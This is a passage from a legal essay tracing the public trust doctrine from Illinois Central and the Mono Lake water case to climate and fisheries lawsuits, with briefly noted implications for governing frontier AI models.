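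- parcels whose disposal causes no "substantial impairment of the public interest in the lands and waters remaining".

A grant has to satisfy only one of the two exceptions. The word "therein" narrows the first, since it refers to the public's interest in the lands and waters themselves. Selling lakebed to pay for schools would benefit the public, but it would not improve anyone's use of the lake. The second exception, which lawyers call the substantial impairment test, depends on how well the public can use the remaining lands and waters, regardless of what the buyer plans to do.

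Suppose a shipping firm asks for a strip of lakebed to build a cargo pier. Field had this kind of grant in mind for the first exception, because the pier helps people trade across the lake. If the firm wanted the pier only for its own boats, the grant might still pass under the second exception, as long as other ships had plenty of room. A pier across the harbour mouth would fail under both exceptions because it would block other ships.

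The 1892 opinion does not discuss marinas, which are a harder case. If anyone with a boat can rent a berth, a marina promotes navigation in much the same way as a public wharf. A private yacht club has a weaker claim under the first exception because it improves the lake mainly for its members. It could still qualify under the second exception if it took up one corner of a large harbour. It probably would not qualify if it occupied the only sheltered cove for thirty miles, because boats caught in a storm would have nowhere else to go.

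The harbour grant easily fails the second exception, because it left so little of the harbour under state control. The railroad had a better argument under the first, because Chicago needed an outer harbour and the company had the money and motive to build one. But the first exception covers parcels that someone actually uses to promote the public's interest, and the act did not require the railroad to build anything. A grant that obliged the company to open public docks within five years would have been a closer case. Field would probably still have refused it, since his main objection was that the state would lose control of the whole harbour.

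The test has a gap because a legislature could sell the harbour in a hundred small pieces, each harmless on its own. The second exception depends on what remains, so a court could count the earlier sales and become stricter as the public's share shrinks. Field did not say that courts must do this, or how much a state may sell in total.

### Shiras's dissent

The majority had conceded that a state may sell some of its lakebed. Justice Shiras, dissenting, found it "difficult to see" how the validity of a sale could then depend on the size of the parcel. In his view, if the legislature has the power to sell, it should also decide how much to sell and how the sale will affect the public's interest, because those are questions of policy. Field named no constitutional clause that draws the line where he did. Partly for this reason, lawyers still argue over whether the rule is federal or state law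 and whether it binds the national government.

Precedent also supported Shiras. In a California case, the Supreme Court had described a state's title to land under tidal water as "absolute property", which it could dispose of as it thought proper, subject to the right of navigation. In a New Jersey case that he considered very similar to this one, the Court had said that a state could grant such land to the owner of the shore or to a stranger, as it saw fit. Even Illinois seemed to believe that the lakebed could be sold. In its complaint, it objected that the railroad's claims were "preventing an advantageous sale", and it asked the Court to confirm its right to dispose of the harbour rights "at its pleasure".

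Shiras also denied that the state had given up any power of government. The railroad would hold the lakebed as any owner holds land, subject to the state's laws. The act forbade the company to obstruct the harbour and let the legislature control its charges. The state could go to court if the company ever abused its position. Shiras accepted the majority's account of the public's rights in navigable water, but he could not see how the grant had violated them.

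On the contract, Shiras agreed that courts should read a grant of public property strictly, in the state's favour, but he thought the words of this one were plain. The railroad would have permanent possession, and the state would have its 7 per cent. If Illinois came to regret the bargain because Chicago had grown so much, it could condemn the land and pay the owner, as governments do with any land they need. If a state could simply cancel its grants, nobody would be secure in land that came from the government. Shiras himself quoted *Stone v. Mississippi*, where Waite said that it was far too late to deny constitutional protection to contracts in corporate charters.

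Courts often decide questions of degree, so his argument about size is less damaging than it first appears. American law, for instance, treats regulation as a taking only when it becomes heavy enough. Field can also answer that the acreage was just evidence of who would run the harbour afterwards. The argument about regulation is harder to answer. If a state keeps its full power to make laws for a harbour, it is not obvious that it must also own the bed. The best reply is that regulation is good at stopping an owner from doing harm but poor at making him build, so the railroad could have obeyed every law and still not built the docks Chicago needed.

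Condemnation would have protected the company, but the state would have had to buy back the lakebed at its new value after granting it for a share of future receipts. According to Field, Chicago had gained nearly a million people since 1869. Shiras would presumably have said that anyone who sells land too early faces the same problem. But cancelling the grant cost the company little, since it had paid nothing for the lakebed. A company that had spent twenty years and a large sum building docks would have had a much stronger complaint.

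### What the archives show

Field described a privileged corporation that had obtained a priceless public resource from a careless legislature. Sax repeated this account in 1970 and found hardly any public benefit in the grant. Richard Epstein, a legal scholar far more supportive of private property, thought it likely that the railroad had underpaid. Sax and Epstein both concluded that a small, organised interest had captured the legislature, and both relied largely on the published court opinions. Kearney and Merrill instead used the railroad's letters and the newspapers and legislative records of the time.

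They found that the Illinois Central did not seek the harbour at first. In December 1866 its president, John Douglas, wrote that he wanted nothing from the legislature that winter "except its good will". A few weeks later a group of prominent Chicagoans introduced a bill to give the lakebed to a company of their own. Members of the group had signed an agreement to share the costs of lobbying and divide any property they obtained. One of the company's named founders was Melville Fuller, who was Chief Justice by the time the case reached the Supreme Court. When he recused himself, he mentioned only that he had been a lawyer in the case.

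The bill alarmed the railroad, because a rival that owned the lakebed could cut the railroad's piers and tracks off from the water. Douglas telegraphed his lobbyist to defeat any bill that let any company build in the lake south of the river. He even supported giving the lakebed to the city. The rival bills failed. In 1868 the railroads negotiated with the city over land for a new station, offering $800,000 for the northern part of the park. Fuller's law partner then offered $1 million for it, and another lawyer offered $1.25 million. The city council could not decide what to do.

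Kearney and Merrill infer that the railroad lost faith in the city at this point. The council might get clear title to the waterfront and then demand a higher price or sell to a rival, so getting everything directly from the legislature was safer. This explanation is plausible, but few of the railroad's letters from 1868 survive, and those from the next January sound more ambitious than defensive. Douglas called the plan "a great undertaking" and was pleased at how quietly it had gone. Still, the company would not have had a monopoly over shipping at Chicago, since the docks along the river would have stayed open.

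The price partly supports the view that the grant was a giveaway. The act priced the park land well below the highest rival bid, although that bidder might never have paid, and nobody was certain that the city owned the land. The state's payment for the lakebed was to be 7 per cent of receipts that might never come. If the company built a busy harbour, that share would not have been trivial, and a legislator from outside Chicago could reasonably prefer it to a plan that gave the city the whole benefit. Kearney and Merrill conclude that a conscientious member might have voted for the act.

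Kearney and Merrill are more critical of how the railroad won its votes. Its chief lobbyist was Alonzo Mack, a doctor, lawyer and former state senator who presided over a hotel dining table in Springfield, the state capital. One newspaper reported that legislators who moved to his table were signalling that they were for sale. Newspapers of the period were fiercely partisan, sometimes invented interviews, and called almost any bill they disliked a "steal", so Kearney and Merrill treat such reports with caution, but they still conclude that the railroad "most probably" used corrupt means.

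Kearney and Merrill call the usual story "a fable", which seems a little strong given what they found about corruption and price. They also show that the legislature had another choice. The bill that the railroad's version replaced would have given the lakebed to the city to hold "in trust forever". The city could have leased the land for up to ninety-nine years but not sold it. Nobody can know whether the city would have built the harbour any sooner. Still, the usual story gets the railroad's motives largely wrong, and it leaves out the private rivals who might have taken the lakebed if the railroad had not.

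Field's legal rule did not depend on corruption. He noted that the act's passage had attracted "much criticism", but the majority found too little evidence that the legislature had broken the state constitution's rules of procedure. Under his reasoning, Illinois could have taken the harbour back even if every legislator had been honest and the railroad had paid a good price.

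## Mono Lake and the duty to keep supervising what was granted

Joseph Sax's 1970 article revived the public trust doctrine and made it a favourite subject of legal scholars. Huffman (2015), in *Why Liberating the Public Trust Doctrine Is Bad for the Public*, searched a large legal database and found 291 articles with the doctrine's name in the title, none older than Sax's. In 1983, California's highest court applied the doctrine to the water supply of Los Angeles.

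### Sax's case for the courts

Sax distrusted legislatures when a project would benefit a few people greatly and harm many people slightly. Suppose a developer would gain $10 million by filling part of a bay, and a million residents would each lose $20 worth of enjoyment. The project would do twice as much harm as good, but the developer would hire lobbyists, and hardly any resident would write a letter over $20. *Joseph Sax and the Idea of the Public Trust* (Rose, 2003) links Sax's revival of the doctrine to a growing concern that interest groups' influence kept governments from managing large, diffuse resources well.

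Sax wanted judges to make officials reconsider doubtful decisions in public, where the scattered majority had a chance to notice. He did not ask judges to manage the bay themselves. Klass's *Modern Public Trust Principles* lists the cases Sax relied on. In a 1966 case, the highest court in Massachusetts struck down an agreement for a private commercial development on 4,000 acres of a public park because the legislature had never clearly approved such a project. Legislators could still approve it, but they would have to do so explicitly and answer to voters.

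Judges had developed these techniques for parks and lakebeds. According to Klass, Sax thought they would work equally well in disputes over air pollution, pesticides, strip mining and the filling of privately owned wetlands, where the government might not be selling anything. The traditional cases protected navigation, commerce and fishing on tidal or navigable water. In his 1980 article *Liberating the Public Trust Doctrine from Its Historical Shackles*, Sax urged courts to stop treating those categories as the doctrine's limits. The article appeared in a collection from a conference at the University of California, Davis, which Legal Planet's *The Public Trust Doctrine Revisited* (2012) describes as the first conference on the doctrine's role in modern environmental law. The California Supreme Court cited several papers from the collection when it decided the Mono Lake case in 1983.

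### Los Angeles and the lake

Mono Lake lies just east of Yosemite National Park. It has no outlet, so water leaves mostly by evaporation and the salt stays behind. No fish live in it, but its brine shrimp feed vast numbers of migrating birds, and most of the state's California gulls nested on its islands. Five streams carried snowmelt into it from the Sierra Nevada.

Los Angeles had already taken nearly all the water of the Owens Valley, south of Mono Lake, and Owens Lake had become an alkali flat. In 1940 the city applied to the state water board to take the flow of four of the five streams that feed Mono Lake. Local people objected that the lake would fall. The board agreed that this was unfortunate but said that, because the law ranked domestic use above all others, "there is apparently nothing that this office can do to prevent it". The California Supreme Court quotes this passage in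 *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983) and describes what followed.

Between 1940 and 1970 the city took an average of 57,067 acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot is enough to cover an acre one foot deep), and the lake fell by about 1.1 feet a year. A second aqueduct opened in 1970, and over the next decade the city took an average of 99,580 acre-feet a year. By October 1979 the lake was 43 feet lower than before the diversions began and had shrunk from 85 square miles to about 60. Coyotes had crossed the newly dry ground to the gulls' main nesting island. In 1981, 95 per cent of the gull chicks that hatched at the lake died before maturity. The city blamed hot weather and human activity, among other things.

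The city expected the lake to fall another 43 feet over 80 to 100 years and then stabilise at a little under half its original area. The environmental groups predicted that within 50 years it would hold less than a fifth of its natural volume, and feared it might dry up. A 1979 state and federal study recommended cutting exports to 15,000 acre-feet a year, but a bill to do this did not pass.

That failure resembles the pattern Sax described, though not exactly. The city's water department was well organised, but it supplied millions of people, so the lake's defenders were not obviously the larger group.

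The National Audubon Society, the Mono Lake Committee and others sued in May 1979. The city argued that private groups had no standing, but the court held that any member of the public may sue over harm to the trust. The groups argued that the trust was older than every water permit and therefore limited all of them, which implied that much of California was using its water unlawfully. The city argued that the modern water code had absorbed the trust. It claimed that a licence gave the holder a vested right to take the water for ever, whatever happened to the lake, and that the state could not withdraw this right without paying. A lower court had agreed with the city that the water code was the only test.

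California's attorney general proposed a third position, that any public use counts as a trust use. The Supreme Court rejected it because the trust would then place no limit on where the state could send the water.

### A grant that is never final

The court first had to explain how a trust over navigable water could cover four streams too small for boats. It relied on an 1884 decision against gold miners who had washed 600,000 cubic yards of sand and gravel a year into a river, clogging navigable water downstream. The court reasoned that if the state could stop miners from doing this, it could also stop people from draining a navigable lake by diverting the streams that feed it. Extending the trust to the lake's gulls and scenery was easier, because the court had held in *Marks v. Whitney* (1971) that the trust protects natural habitat as well as shipping and fishing.

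The rule from *Illinois Central* was harder to apply. Field had allowed a state to give up trust property only if the grant promoted the public's use of the water or left that use substantially unharmed. The Los Angeles permit would fail both tests, because piping water to homes hundreds of miles away does nothing for people at Mono Lake, and taking most of the inflow plainly harms the lake. Many other permits would have failed for the same reasons. Justice Allen Broussard, writing for the court, called it "disingenuous" to hold that such diversions had always been improper when California's cities and economy had grown up relying on them.

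The court therefore allowed the state to license someone to take water even if this harms the lake and serves no trust purpose. Before granting the licence, the state must consider the harm and avoid it as far as feasible. To compensate for the looser rule, the state has a duty of continuing supervision after the grant and may change the terms when knowledge or needs change. Broussard relaxed the rule only for flowing water. California did not depend on selling tidelands, so the old restrictions on selling them stayed in place.

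*Illinois Central* concerned whether the legislature had the power to make the grant, whereas *National Audubon* let the state cut back the city's permit even if it was valid. If the board had counted the gulls and studied the lake's salt in 1940, then concluded that Los Angeles needed the water more, a later board could still have reopened the decision, though the argument for doing so would have been weaker. The argument was strong in 1983 because, as the court put it, "no responsible body" had ever assessed the effect of taking that water.

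The ruling also turned the state's power to revisit a grant into a duty. Illinois had chosen to take its harbour back. In California, the legislature had not acted and the board had thought itself powerless in 1940, but private citizens won a ruling that the state must reconsider the water rights it had granted.

In another respect, the duty is weaker than Field's rule, because the state must review the city's water rights but may then decide that the city should keep the water. The court itself did not order the city to take less water. All six justices who took part agreed on this relationship between the trust and water rights. Justice Frank Richardson dissented only because he thought the groups should have gone to the water board first.

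Dunning (1983), in *The Mono Lake Decision*, describes the ruling as a logical extension of how courts had already applied the trust to land. An Idaho case from the same year supports him. Regalia (2021), in *The Public Trust Doctrine and the Climate Crisis*, recounts how the Idaho Supreme Court let a yacht club build a 112-boat marina that obstructed about 0.01 per cent of Lake Coeur d'Alene, but added that the state could later decide the marina was no longer compatible with the trust.

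Not all other western states have followed California on water. *A Short History of the Public Trust Doctrine* (Ryan, 2020) explains that most of them give the first person to divert water a potentially indefinite right to keep taking the same amount, which is hard to combine with permanent review. Idaho has since rejected the trust as a limit on such rights, and Nevada has taken a mixed approach. In 2018, a California appeal court extended the trust further, to groundwater that feeds a navigable river.

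### Why the court saw no taking

Los Angeles stood to lose a great deal of water, and the state was not offering to pay for it. The court relied on the rule that nobody in California owns the water in a stream. A permit gives its holder a right to use the water, and the state constitution has excluded unreasonable use from that right since 1928. The court added that no one can acquire a vested right to take water in a way that harms the trust. If the city never had such a right, the state would not be taking property by cutting back the diversions.

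The court borrowed this reasoning from cases about land. In 1913 it held that the buyers of about 80,000 acres of tideland sold by state officials owned the soil subject to the public's right to use the water above it. It applied the same idea to tidelands at Berkeley in 1980, and denied that it was taking anyone's title away. Owners in these cases could claim compensation for things they had built if the state seized them or ordered their removal. By analogy, Los Angeles would keep its tunnels, reservoirs and power stations. The court did not say whether the state would owe the city anything if its tunnels carried less water.

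The city had paid for some rights at Mono Lake by buying out landowners along the streams and the shore, and in 1934 it went to court to force the remaining owners to sell. But those owners could sell only their private rights, so the payments do not show that the city had bought the public's claim on the lake.

### The lake since 1983

The lake got its water back slowly. A trial court halted the diversions in 1989. The state water board then held a 43-day hearing, with expert witnesses and tens of thousands of pages of evidence, according to a board presentation. In September 1994 it issued Decision 1631, which guaranteed minimum flows in the four streams, restricted exports and set a target level for the lake of 6,392 feet above sea level. *Mono Basin Update* (2026), a presentation by the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, puts the resulting fall in exports at 85 per cent.

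| | Surface of Mono Lake, feet above sea level |
|---|---|
| Before the diversions | 6,416 |
| October 1979 | 6,373 |
| The city's long-term forecast if diversions had continued | 6,330 |
| Target set in 1994 | 6,392 |
| 1 April 2026 | 6,382.75 |

According to the last reading, in the Mono Lake Committee's *April 1 Mono Lake level* (2026), the lake has risen almost ten feet since 1979 and needs to rise another nine to reach its target. Hindustan Times' *In 1994, California ordered Los Angeles to curb its Mono Lake diversions* (2026) confirmed in October that the lake was still short of that level.

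The duty of continuing supervision was not enough to make the board keep its own timetable. In 1994 it had promised to hold a hearing on further changes if the lake was not close to the target by 2014. FISHBIO's *It needs more water*, a reposted Los Angeles Times report, calls this assessment "long overdue". On 17 March 2026 the board finally told its staff to prepare for a hearing on whether to change the diversions (State Water Board, 2026).

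The city planned to export 16,000 acre-feet in 2026, the most the rules allowed. The Mono Lake Committee's *2026 Mono Lake Level Forecast* (2026) equates this to a third of a foot of lake level. Scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, built a model of the lake for the board. The Mono Lake Committee's *State Water Board’s March 17, 2026 meeting on Mono Lake makes headlines* (2026) reports their estimate that the lake would be about four feet higher without the city's use of the streams. At that level, the lake would still be about five feet below the target.

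In LADWP's *Mono Basin Water Rights* (2026), a letter to the board, Los Angeles says it welcomes a hearing but stresses that its four million residents and businesses still need water from the basin. California Policy Center's *The Economics of Managing Mono Lake* doubts the case for an immediate halt to exports, and notes that the existing rules would already cut them to 4,500 acre-feet if the lake fell below 6,380 feet. In 1983 the court left it to the board to weigh these competing needs.

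### Huffman's objections

Huffman accepts a narrow version of the public trust doctrine, in which everyone may sail and fish on navigable water and no owner may obstruct them, but he objects to what Sax and his followers added.

One objection is that judges are doing the work of elected legislators. Creating a new public right means making law, and Huffman argues that the American constitution gives that job to the legislature. He thinks good intentions make the danger worse, because some judge will always exceed their authority in order to do good, and later judges will cite the decision as precedent. He quotes a magazine article that praised one version of the doctrine as "a brilliant end run" around presidents, governors and Congress.

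This objection is less convincing against *National Audubon* than against some of the theories he discusses. The judges sent the decision about the lake back to be reconsidered, and Broussard pointed to statutes of 1955, 1959 and 1969 in which the legislature itself had recognised recreation and wildlife as legitimate uses of water. Klass proposes to build on such statutes and on state constitutions, to give judges standards that voters' representatives approved. Blumm, whom Ryan quotes, calls the doctrine "a democratizing force" because it prevents monopolies and makes officials answer to the public.

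Part of the objection still holds, because Broussard also said that the trust remained useful in case the legislature repealed the statutes. A duty that outlasts repeal does limit what voters can choose. Supporters have to defend that limit, and their best argument for it is Sax's doubts about legislatures. Lazarus, who argued the Mono Lake case for the federal government as a young lawyer, became an early academic critic of the doctrine, partly because he thought it impeded better legislation. In *Judicial Missteps, Legislative Dysfunction, and the Public Trust Doctrine* (2015), he moves some way towards the supporters' view, listing legislative dysfunction under the heading "What I got wrong".

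Huffman also argues that the expanded doctrine makes property insecure. If a court announces a public right where people had believed there was a private one, it upsets their plans, and they bear the loss unless someone compensates them. He doesn't think a public right existed all along just because someone says it did.

Los Angeles is a good example for him. The board told the city in 1940 that nothing could stand in the way of its application, and in 1974 it confirmed the city's rights in permanent licences without holding a hearing. The city built tunnels and power stations on that basis. The court replied that the state must take such reliance into account when it decides how much water to reallocate, but that reliance cannot prevent the state from deciding. That protects the city less than compensation would. But people at Mono Lake had relied on the lake for much longer than the city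 had relied on the permit, and a permanent right would have bound California to a decision that its own officials regretted when they made it.

The last objection is that the expanded doctrine rests on invented history. Besides attacking the Roman story, Huffman denies that the English Crown held the shore for the public's benefit. He writes that the Crown used the presumption that the king owned the shore to claim land from families who had held it for generations without papers, and then sold the land for profit.

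*National Audubon* is open to this criticism, since Broussard moved from Justinian to the English public trust in a single sentence. His decision did not depend on that sentence, because he had California cases going back to 1884. But California's highest court did not clearly extend the trust to habitat until 1971, three decades after Los Angeles got its permit, so it is hard to argue that the city took the water in 1940 knowing it might have to give some back for the gulls. The best answer is that the city had some warning about the lake's other values. In a mid-1930s case between the city and Mono Lake landowners, a court had rejected the city's argument that keeping water in the lake for scenery and recreation was unreasonable.

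Huffman adds that judges have mostly ignored Sax. By his count in January 2015, 917 articles had cited the 1970 article, but only about three dozen courts had. The 1980 article had been cited in 179 articles and six judicial opinions. Together, the two articles had 26 academic citations for each judicial one, compared with 14 for an article by Sax on takings. Huffman doubts that this proves much. Courts can also adopt an idea without citing the professor who proposed it, so the outcomes of cases are better evidence.

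### How often the trust changes the result

Regalia tried to measure those outcomes. He and his research assistants searched two legal databases for state court decisions from the previous sixty years that mentioned the public trust. He describes the sample as covering thirty states, although his list names only twenty-four. The search produced several thousand decisions, many of which used the words "public trust" in an unrelated sense. After removing these, the team read the remaining 288 and sorted them by what the court had done with the doctrine.

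| What the court did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Used the trust to change a water allocation or protect a water resource | 52 |
| Used it to strike down legislation | 10 |
| Used it to prevent harm in some other way | 6 |
| Held that it did not protect the use in question | 91 |
| Held that it did not cover the body of water | 2 |
| Held that it did not apply to the state's action | 8 |
| Disposed of the claim as unsuitable for a court to decide | 14 |
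| Mentioned the trust without applying it | 99 |
| Mentioned it only in a dissent | 6 |

Regalia counts the first two rows as successes, which gives 62 cases, or 21.5 per cent. He says the trust seems to have made little difference to the final result even in most of those, and he found no sign that successes were becoming more common. He concludes that courts use the doctrine more often as a platitude than as a working rule.

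The percentage depends heavily on which cases are counted. In more than a third of the sample, the trust came up only in passing or in a dissent. Without those cases, the success rate is about 34 per cent. The successes also vary. Several come from New Jersey, where judges used the trust to open beaches to people from out of town, which helped the public but did not protect any water. In a Montana case, the court struck down part of a law because it gave the public too much, including a right to build duck blinds on private stream beds. In 1976 the Illinois Supreme Court reached a result Field would have approved of when it stopped the state from conveying 194.6 acres of Lake Michigan to a steel company for $100 an acre.

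Regalia does not present his study as a rigorous empirical one, and says that coding some cases required judgment calls. He reports no test of whether two readers would have classified the same case the same way. He also doesn't compare the results with those for other legal claims, so it is hard to know whether 21.5 per cent is low for people who sue over natural resources.

Regalia also left out California, because scholars had already studied it closely. A similar search there found more than 100 cases, compared with an average of fewer than ten per state in his sample. Including them might not have raised the success rate, since he cites scholars who found that California's courts usually defer to agencies on trust questions and had never set aside an agency's decision on that ground. But a count of court decisions can miss much of the doctrine's effect. The 1983 ruling did not return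 any water to Mono Lake. The water board made the lasting cut in diversions eleven years later, in an administrative decision that Regalia's method would not have counted.

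## Lawsuits over the atmosphere and fisheries

In the Mono Lake case, California's highest court made the state reconsider water rights it had already granted. Plaintiffs in lawsuits over the climate and fish have gone further. They argue that a government can breach its trust by letting the trust property deteriorate, even if it never sells any of it, and they want judges to make the government act. Such claims have failed against the federal government, but in August 2026 a state judge in North Carolina accepted one after a full trial.

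### Juliana v. United States

In August 2015, 21 people aged 8 to 19 sued the United States in a federal court in Oregon. Our Children's Trust, a non-profit organisation that brings climate cases for young people, represented them. Its founder had taken advice from Mary Christina Wood, the legal scholar whose list of trustee duties Quirke adopted. The plaintiffs said the government had known that burning fossil fuels was dangerous but had continued to permit and encourage it. They argued that this violated both their constitutional rights to life, liberty and property and the government's duty as trustee. They wanted the court to order a plan for reducing carbon dioxide emissions.

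No single government can control the atmosphere the way Illinois could control its harbour. The air over Oregon contains carbon dioxide from all over the world, and cutting American emissions would not stop anyone else's. Smith (2021), in *The Federal Public Trust Doctrine of Illinois Central*, describes how young plaintiffs in an earlier case addressed this problem by calling the federal government a co-trustee of the atmosphere, with a duty to cut only the country's equitable share of emissions.

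Judge Ann Aiken let *Juliana* go ahead in November 2016. She held that people have a fundamental right to "a climate system capable of sustaining human life", and that the public trust binds the federal government. She thought the atmosphere might well be trust property but did not need to decide, because the plaintiffs had also complained of damage to the federally controlled sea off the American coast, which fits the traditional doctrine much better.

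The government then spent two years trying to prevent a trial. The Supreme Court paused the case ten days before the trial was due to start in October 2018. It lifted the pause two weeks later, but the trial never took place. In January 2020 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, voted two to one to order Aiken to dismiss the case.

The plaintiffs lost on standing. To sue in federal court, a person must show that they have a concrete injury, that the defendant helped to cause it, and that a court order would probably help. The majority thought at least some plaintiffs could meet the first two requirements. According to Smith, the judges acknowledged that climate change is an existential threat and that the government had contributed to it by more than inaction. They ruled against the plaintiffs "reluctantly" on the third requirement, because a plan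 to cut emissions would involve "a host of complex policy decisions" that belong to Congress and the president. Judge Josephine Staton, dissenting, thought an order that slowed the damage would be enough of a remedy, even if it could not stop climate change.

The plaintiffs then dropped their request for a plan and asked mainly for a declaration of their rights. In May 2024 the Ninth Circuit ordered that version dismissed too, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. After almost ten years, no appeals court had ruled on whether the government owed the plaintiffs any duty as trustee.

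A duty to act is harder for a court to enforce than a ban on selling trust property. In 1892 the Supreme Court only had to declare that Illinois still controlled the bed of its harbour. A court that orders a government to protect the climate has to decide how fast emissions should fall, or supervise the officials who do. The California court avoided this at Mono Lake because a state water board already had the power to change the city's diversions. No federal agency has comparable authority over every source of American emissions.

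### Whether the trust binds the national government

The earlier climate case, *Alec L. v. McCarthy*, had failed for a different reason. In 2012 a federal district court in Washington, DC, dismissed it because the judge considered the public trust doctrine to be purely a matter of state law, which left the plaintiffs without the federal claim they needed to sue in that court. The judge also remarked that they could not cite any case in which a court had treated the atmosphere as trust property.

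He relied on the Supreme Court's remark, in *PPL Montana v. Montana* (2012), that the doctrine "remains a matter of state law". In that case, Montana claimed to own the riverbeds beneath a power company's dams and wanted the company to pay rent for them. The company replied that the state had received only the stretches that were navigable when it joined the Union, and the Court agreed. Montana had warned that such a ruling would undermine the public trust. Justice Anthony Kennedy answered that federal law determines who received the riverbeds at statehood, while each state decides how far its public trust over the water extends. The Court did not have to decide whether the federal government is also a trustee.

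A dictum is a remark that a court did not need for its decision, and it does not strictly bind later courts. The district judge relied on this one anyway because he thought courts should follow the Supreme Court's carefully considered dicta. The appeal court agreed in a short opinion in 2014. Blumm and Schaffer (2015), in *The Federal Public Trust Doctrine*, quote the appeal court's view that the Supreme Court had "directly and categorically rejected" any basis for the doctrine in the federal constitution. The district judge also wrote that even if a federal trust had once existed as judge-made law, Congress had displaced it by passing the Clean Air Act.

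Blumm and Schaffer accept what Kennedy wrote about the states but deny that it settles anything about the federal government. In their view, the trust limits every sovereign. They point out that Justice Field did not base his decision about the Chicago harbour on Illinois law, and that most state courts have treated that decision as binding federal law. They trace the limit to the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers not given to the federal government "to the States respectively, or to the people".

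Smith traces Kennedy's remark partly to Kennedy's own opinion in a 1997 case about the bed of an Idaho lake. That opinion quoted *Appleby v. City of New York*, a 1926 breach-of-contract case. New York City had sold underwater lots in the Hudson River in the 1850s, and the later owners objected when the city dredged the lots and let ships moor above them. Chief Justice William Taft, ruling largely for the owners, wrote in passing that the Chicago decision "was necessarily a statement of Illinois law", but added that courts across the country had recognised its general principle and its exceptions. Smith found no later decision citing *Appleby* that acknowledged this discussion as dictum or analysed the opinion in detail.

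Smith argues persuasively that *Appleby* is poor support for confining the trust to the states. It is not much better support for a federal trust, since a principle can spread across the country because each state's courts adopt it. The Tenth Amendment argument is also weak, because Field never mentioned the amendment. Judge Aiken made a better argument in *Juliana*, reasoning that if Field's principle applies to Idaho as well as Illinois, there is no obvious reason to exempt the federal government. Her argument is most convincing for property such as the seabed, which the federal government holds much as a state holds a lakebed. But the Constitution expressly gives Congress the power to dispose of federal property, and anyone who wants to limit that power needs to explain where the limit comes from.

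These critics have ties to the plaintiffs and to each other. Blumm and Schaffer adapted their article from a brief they wrote for 53 law professors in support of the *Alec L.* plaintiffs, and Smith wrote as a law student with Blumm as a mentor. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Alec L.* Blumm and Schaffer themselves list four other cases in which federal courts read *PPL Montana* as ruling out a federal trust. If those courts are right, a public trust over frontier AI models would have to come from Congress or from individual states.

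### Written rights in Montana and Pennsylvania

Our Children's Trust had more success in Montana, whose constitution has guaranteed "a clean and healthful environment" since 1972. But a state law barred officials from considering greenhouse gases when reviewing the environmental effects of projects such as coal mines and power stations. In *Held v. Montana*, 16 young people challenged this law. A trial judge struck it down in August 2023, and the Montana Supreme Court upheld her decision in December 2024 by six votes to one.

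The *Held* plaintiffs had invoked the public trust too, but they won on the written constitutional right. The remedy was also much simpler than the one sought in *Juliana*, because the judge could help the plaintiffs by striking down a prohibition, without telling officials how much carbon dioxide the state could emit.

Pennsylvania's environmental clause, which voters approved in 1971, is closer to the public trust doctrine because its text creates a trust. It declares the state's public natural resources to be the common property of all the people, "including generations yet to come", and names the state as their trustee. For four decades it achieved little, because courts applied a lenient test that the state nearly always passed. In 2013 the state's Supreme Court struck down parts of a law that forced towns to accept shale gas drilling. Three justices, short of a majority, relied on the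 clause. Blumm and Schaffer quote the three justices' view that the rights it protects are "secured rather than bestowed by the Constitution".

In 2017 a majority of the court adopted a similar approach and used private trust law to work out the details. The state had leased parts of its forests to gas companies and spent some of the royalties on its general budget. The court treated the royalties as proceeds from the sale of trust property, so the state had to use them to conserve natural resources.

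Courts in both states had a written text to rely on, so their decisions are weak evidence of what judges would do with an unwritten trust. The three Pennsylvania justices would reply that the clause only recorded rights people already had. But the clause had little effect for a long time, which suggests that even a written trust depends heavily on how judges interpret it.

### North Carolina's fish

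A lawsuit over North Carolina's coastal fisheries relied on the state's unwritten public trust and two clauses in its constitution. The Coastal Conservation Association, an organisation of recreational anglers, and 86 individuals sued the state in November 2020. Five of the individuals had served on the state's Marine Fisheries Commission, according to the association's *Court rules North Carolina violated legal duty to protect coastal fisheries*. The plaintiffs accused the state of allowing overfishing and letting trawlers destroy habitat in inshore waters.

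Coastal Review's *Appeals court says fisheries lawsuit can move forward* (2022) reports that three appeal judges unanimously let the case proceed despite the state's attempt to have it dismissed. They repeated an old North Carolina ruling that the state could no more abdicate its trust than its police power, a comparison Field made in the Chicago case. The state did not take the case to North Carolina's Supreme Court, according to North Carolina Wildlife Federation's *Marine Fisheries Lawsuit Update*, so the appeal judges' account of the state's duties bound the trial judge.

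| Source of the duty | What the state must do |
|---|---|
| The public trust doctrine, which is unwritten | "manage and protect fisheries for the benefit of the general public" |
| The right to hunt and fish, added to the constitution in 2018 | "keep fisheries safe from injury, harm, or destruction for all time" |
| The constitution's older conservation clause | Protect the fish that people can harvest, for the benefit of all citizens |

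Judge Bryan Collins heard evidence from 20 January to 25 February 2026 and ruled against the state under all three headings on 17 August. His 190-page decision, Wake County Superior Court's *Order in Liability Phase* (2026), starts with the history of the fishery. Commercial finfish catches rose from 40 million pounds in 1972 to more than 90 million in 1981, then fell steeply, and are now half what they were in the early 1970s. Most people who fish from the shore have little or no access to a boat, so they depend on species that come close to land. Witek (2026), in *Court Finds North Carolina Fisheries Managers Violated the Public Trust*, regards these findings as central because the state's duty is to the general public.

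In 1997 the legislature passed a Fisheries Reform Act, which made "long-term viability" the goal for every important stock (a fish population that officials manage as a unit). According to the plaintiffs' experts, a viable stock has enough breeding adults to replace the fish lost to natural causes and fishing, with a margin for bad years. It also includes older fish. If a species that used to live for ten years now rarely lives past four, the cause is almost always overfishing.

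A former director of the state's fisheries agency, who was one of the plaintiffs' experts, applied the state's own criteria to current data and found that none of the 13 stocks the state manages met this standard. The state could not name an exception. The state had banned the harvest of river herring for nearly 15 years because the population had collapsed. Commercial landings of bay scallops had fallen below a thousandth of their historic level. An agency employee admitted that the management of blue crab had not been cautious enough for most of two decades. Another of the plaintiffs' experts called North Carolina's fisheries management the worst he had seen in the United States, but he thought the stocks could still recover.

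The state proposed several easier standards. It argued that it owed nothing to future generations, and that it had done enough if North Carolinians could catch fish of any kind. Three months after the trial, it added that a trustee is liable only for acting in bad faith or without ordinary prudence. It based this on two cases, from 1875 and 1881, about private trustees who had put money into Confederate bonds or currency. Collins refused to apply the test, partly because the state had argued earlier in the case that the doctrine "has nothing to do with private trust law". He added that the state would have lost anyway under modern private trust law, which requires care, skill and caution.

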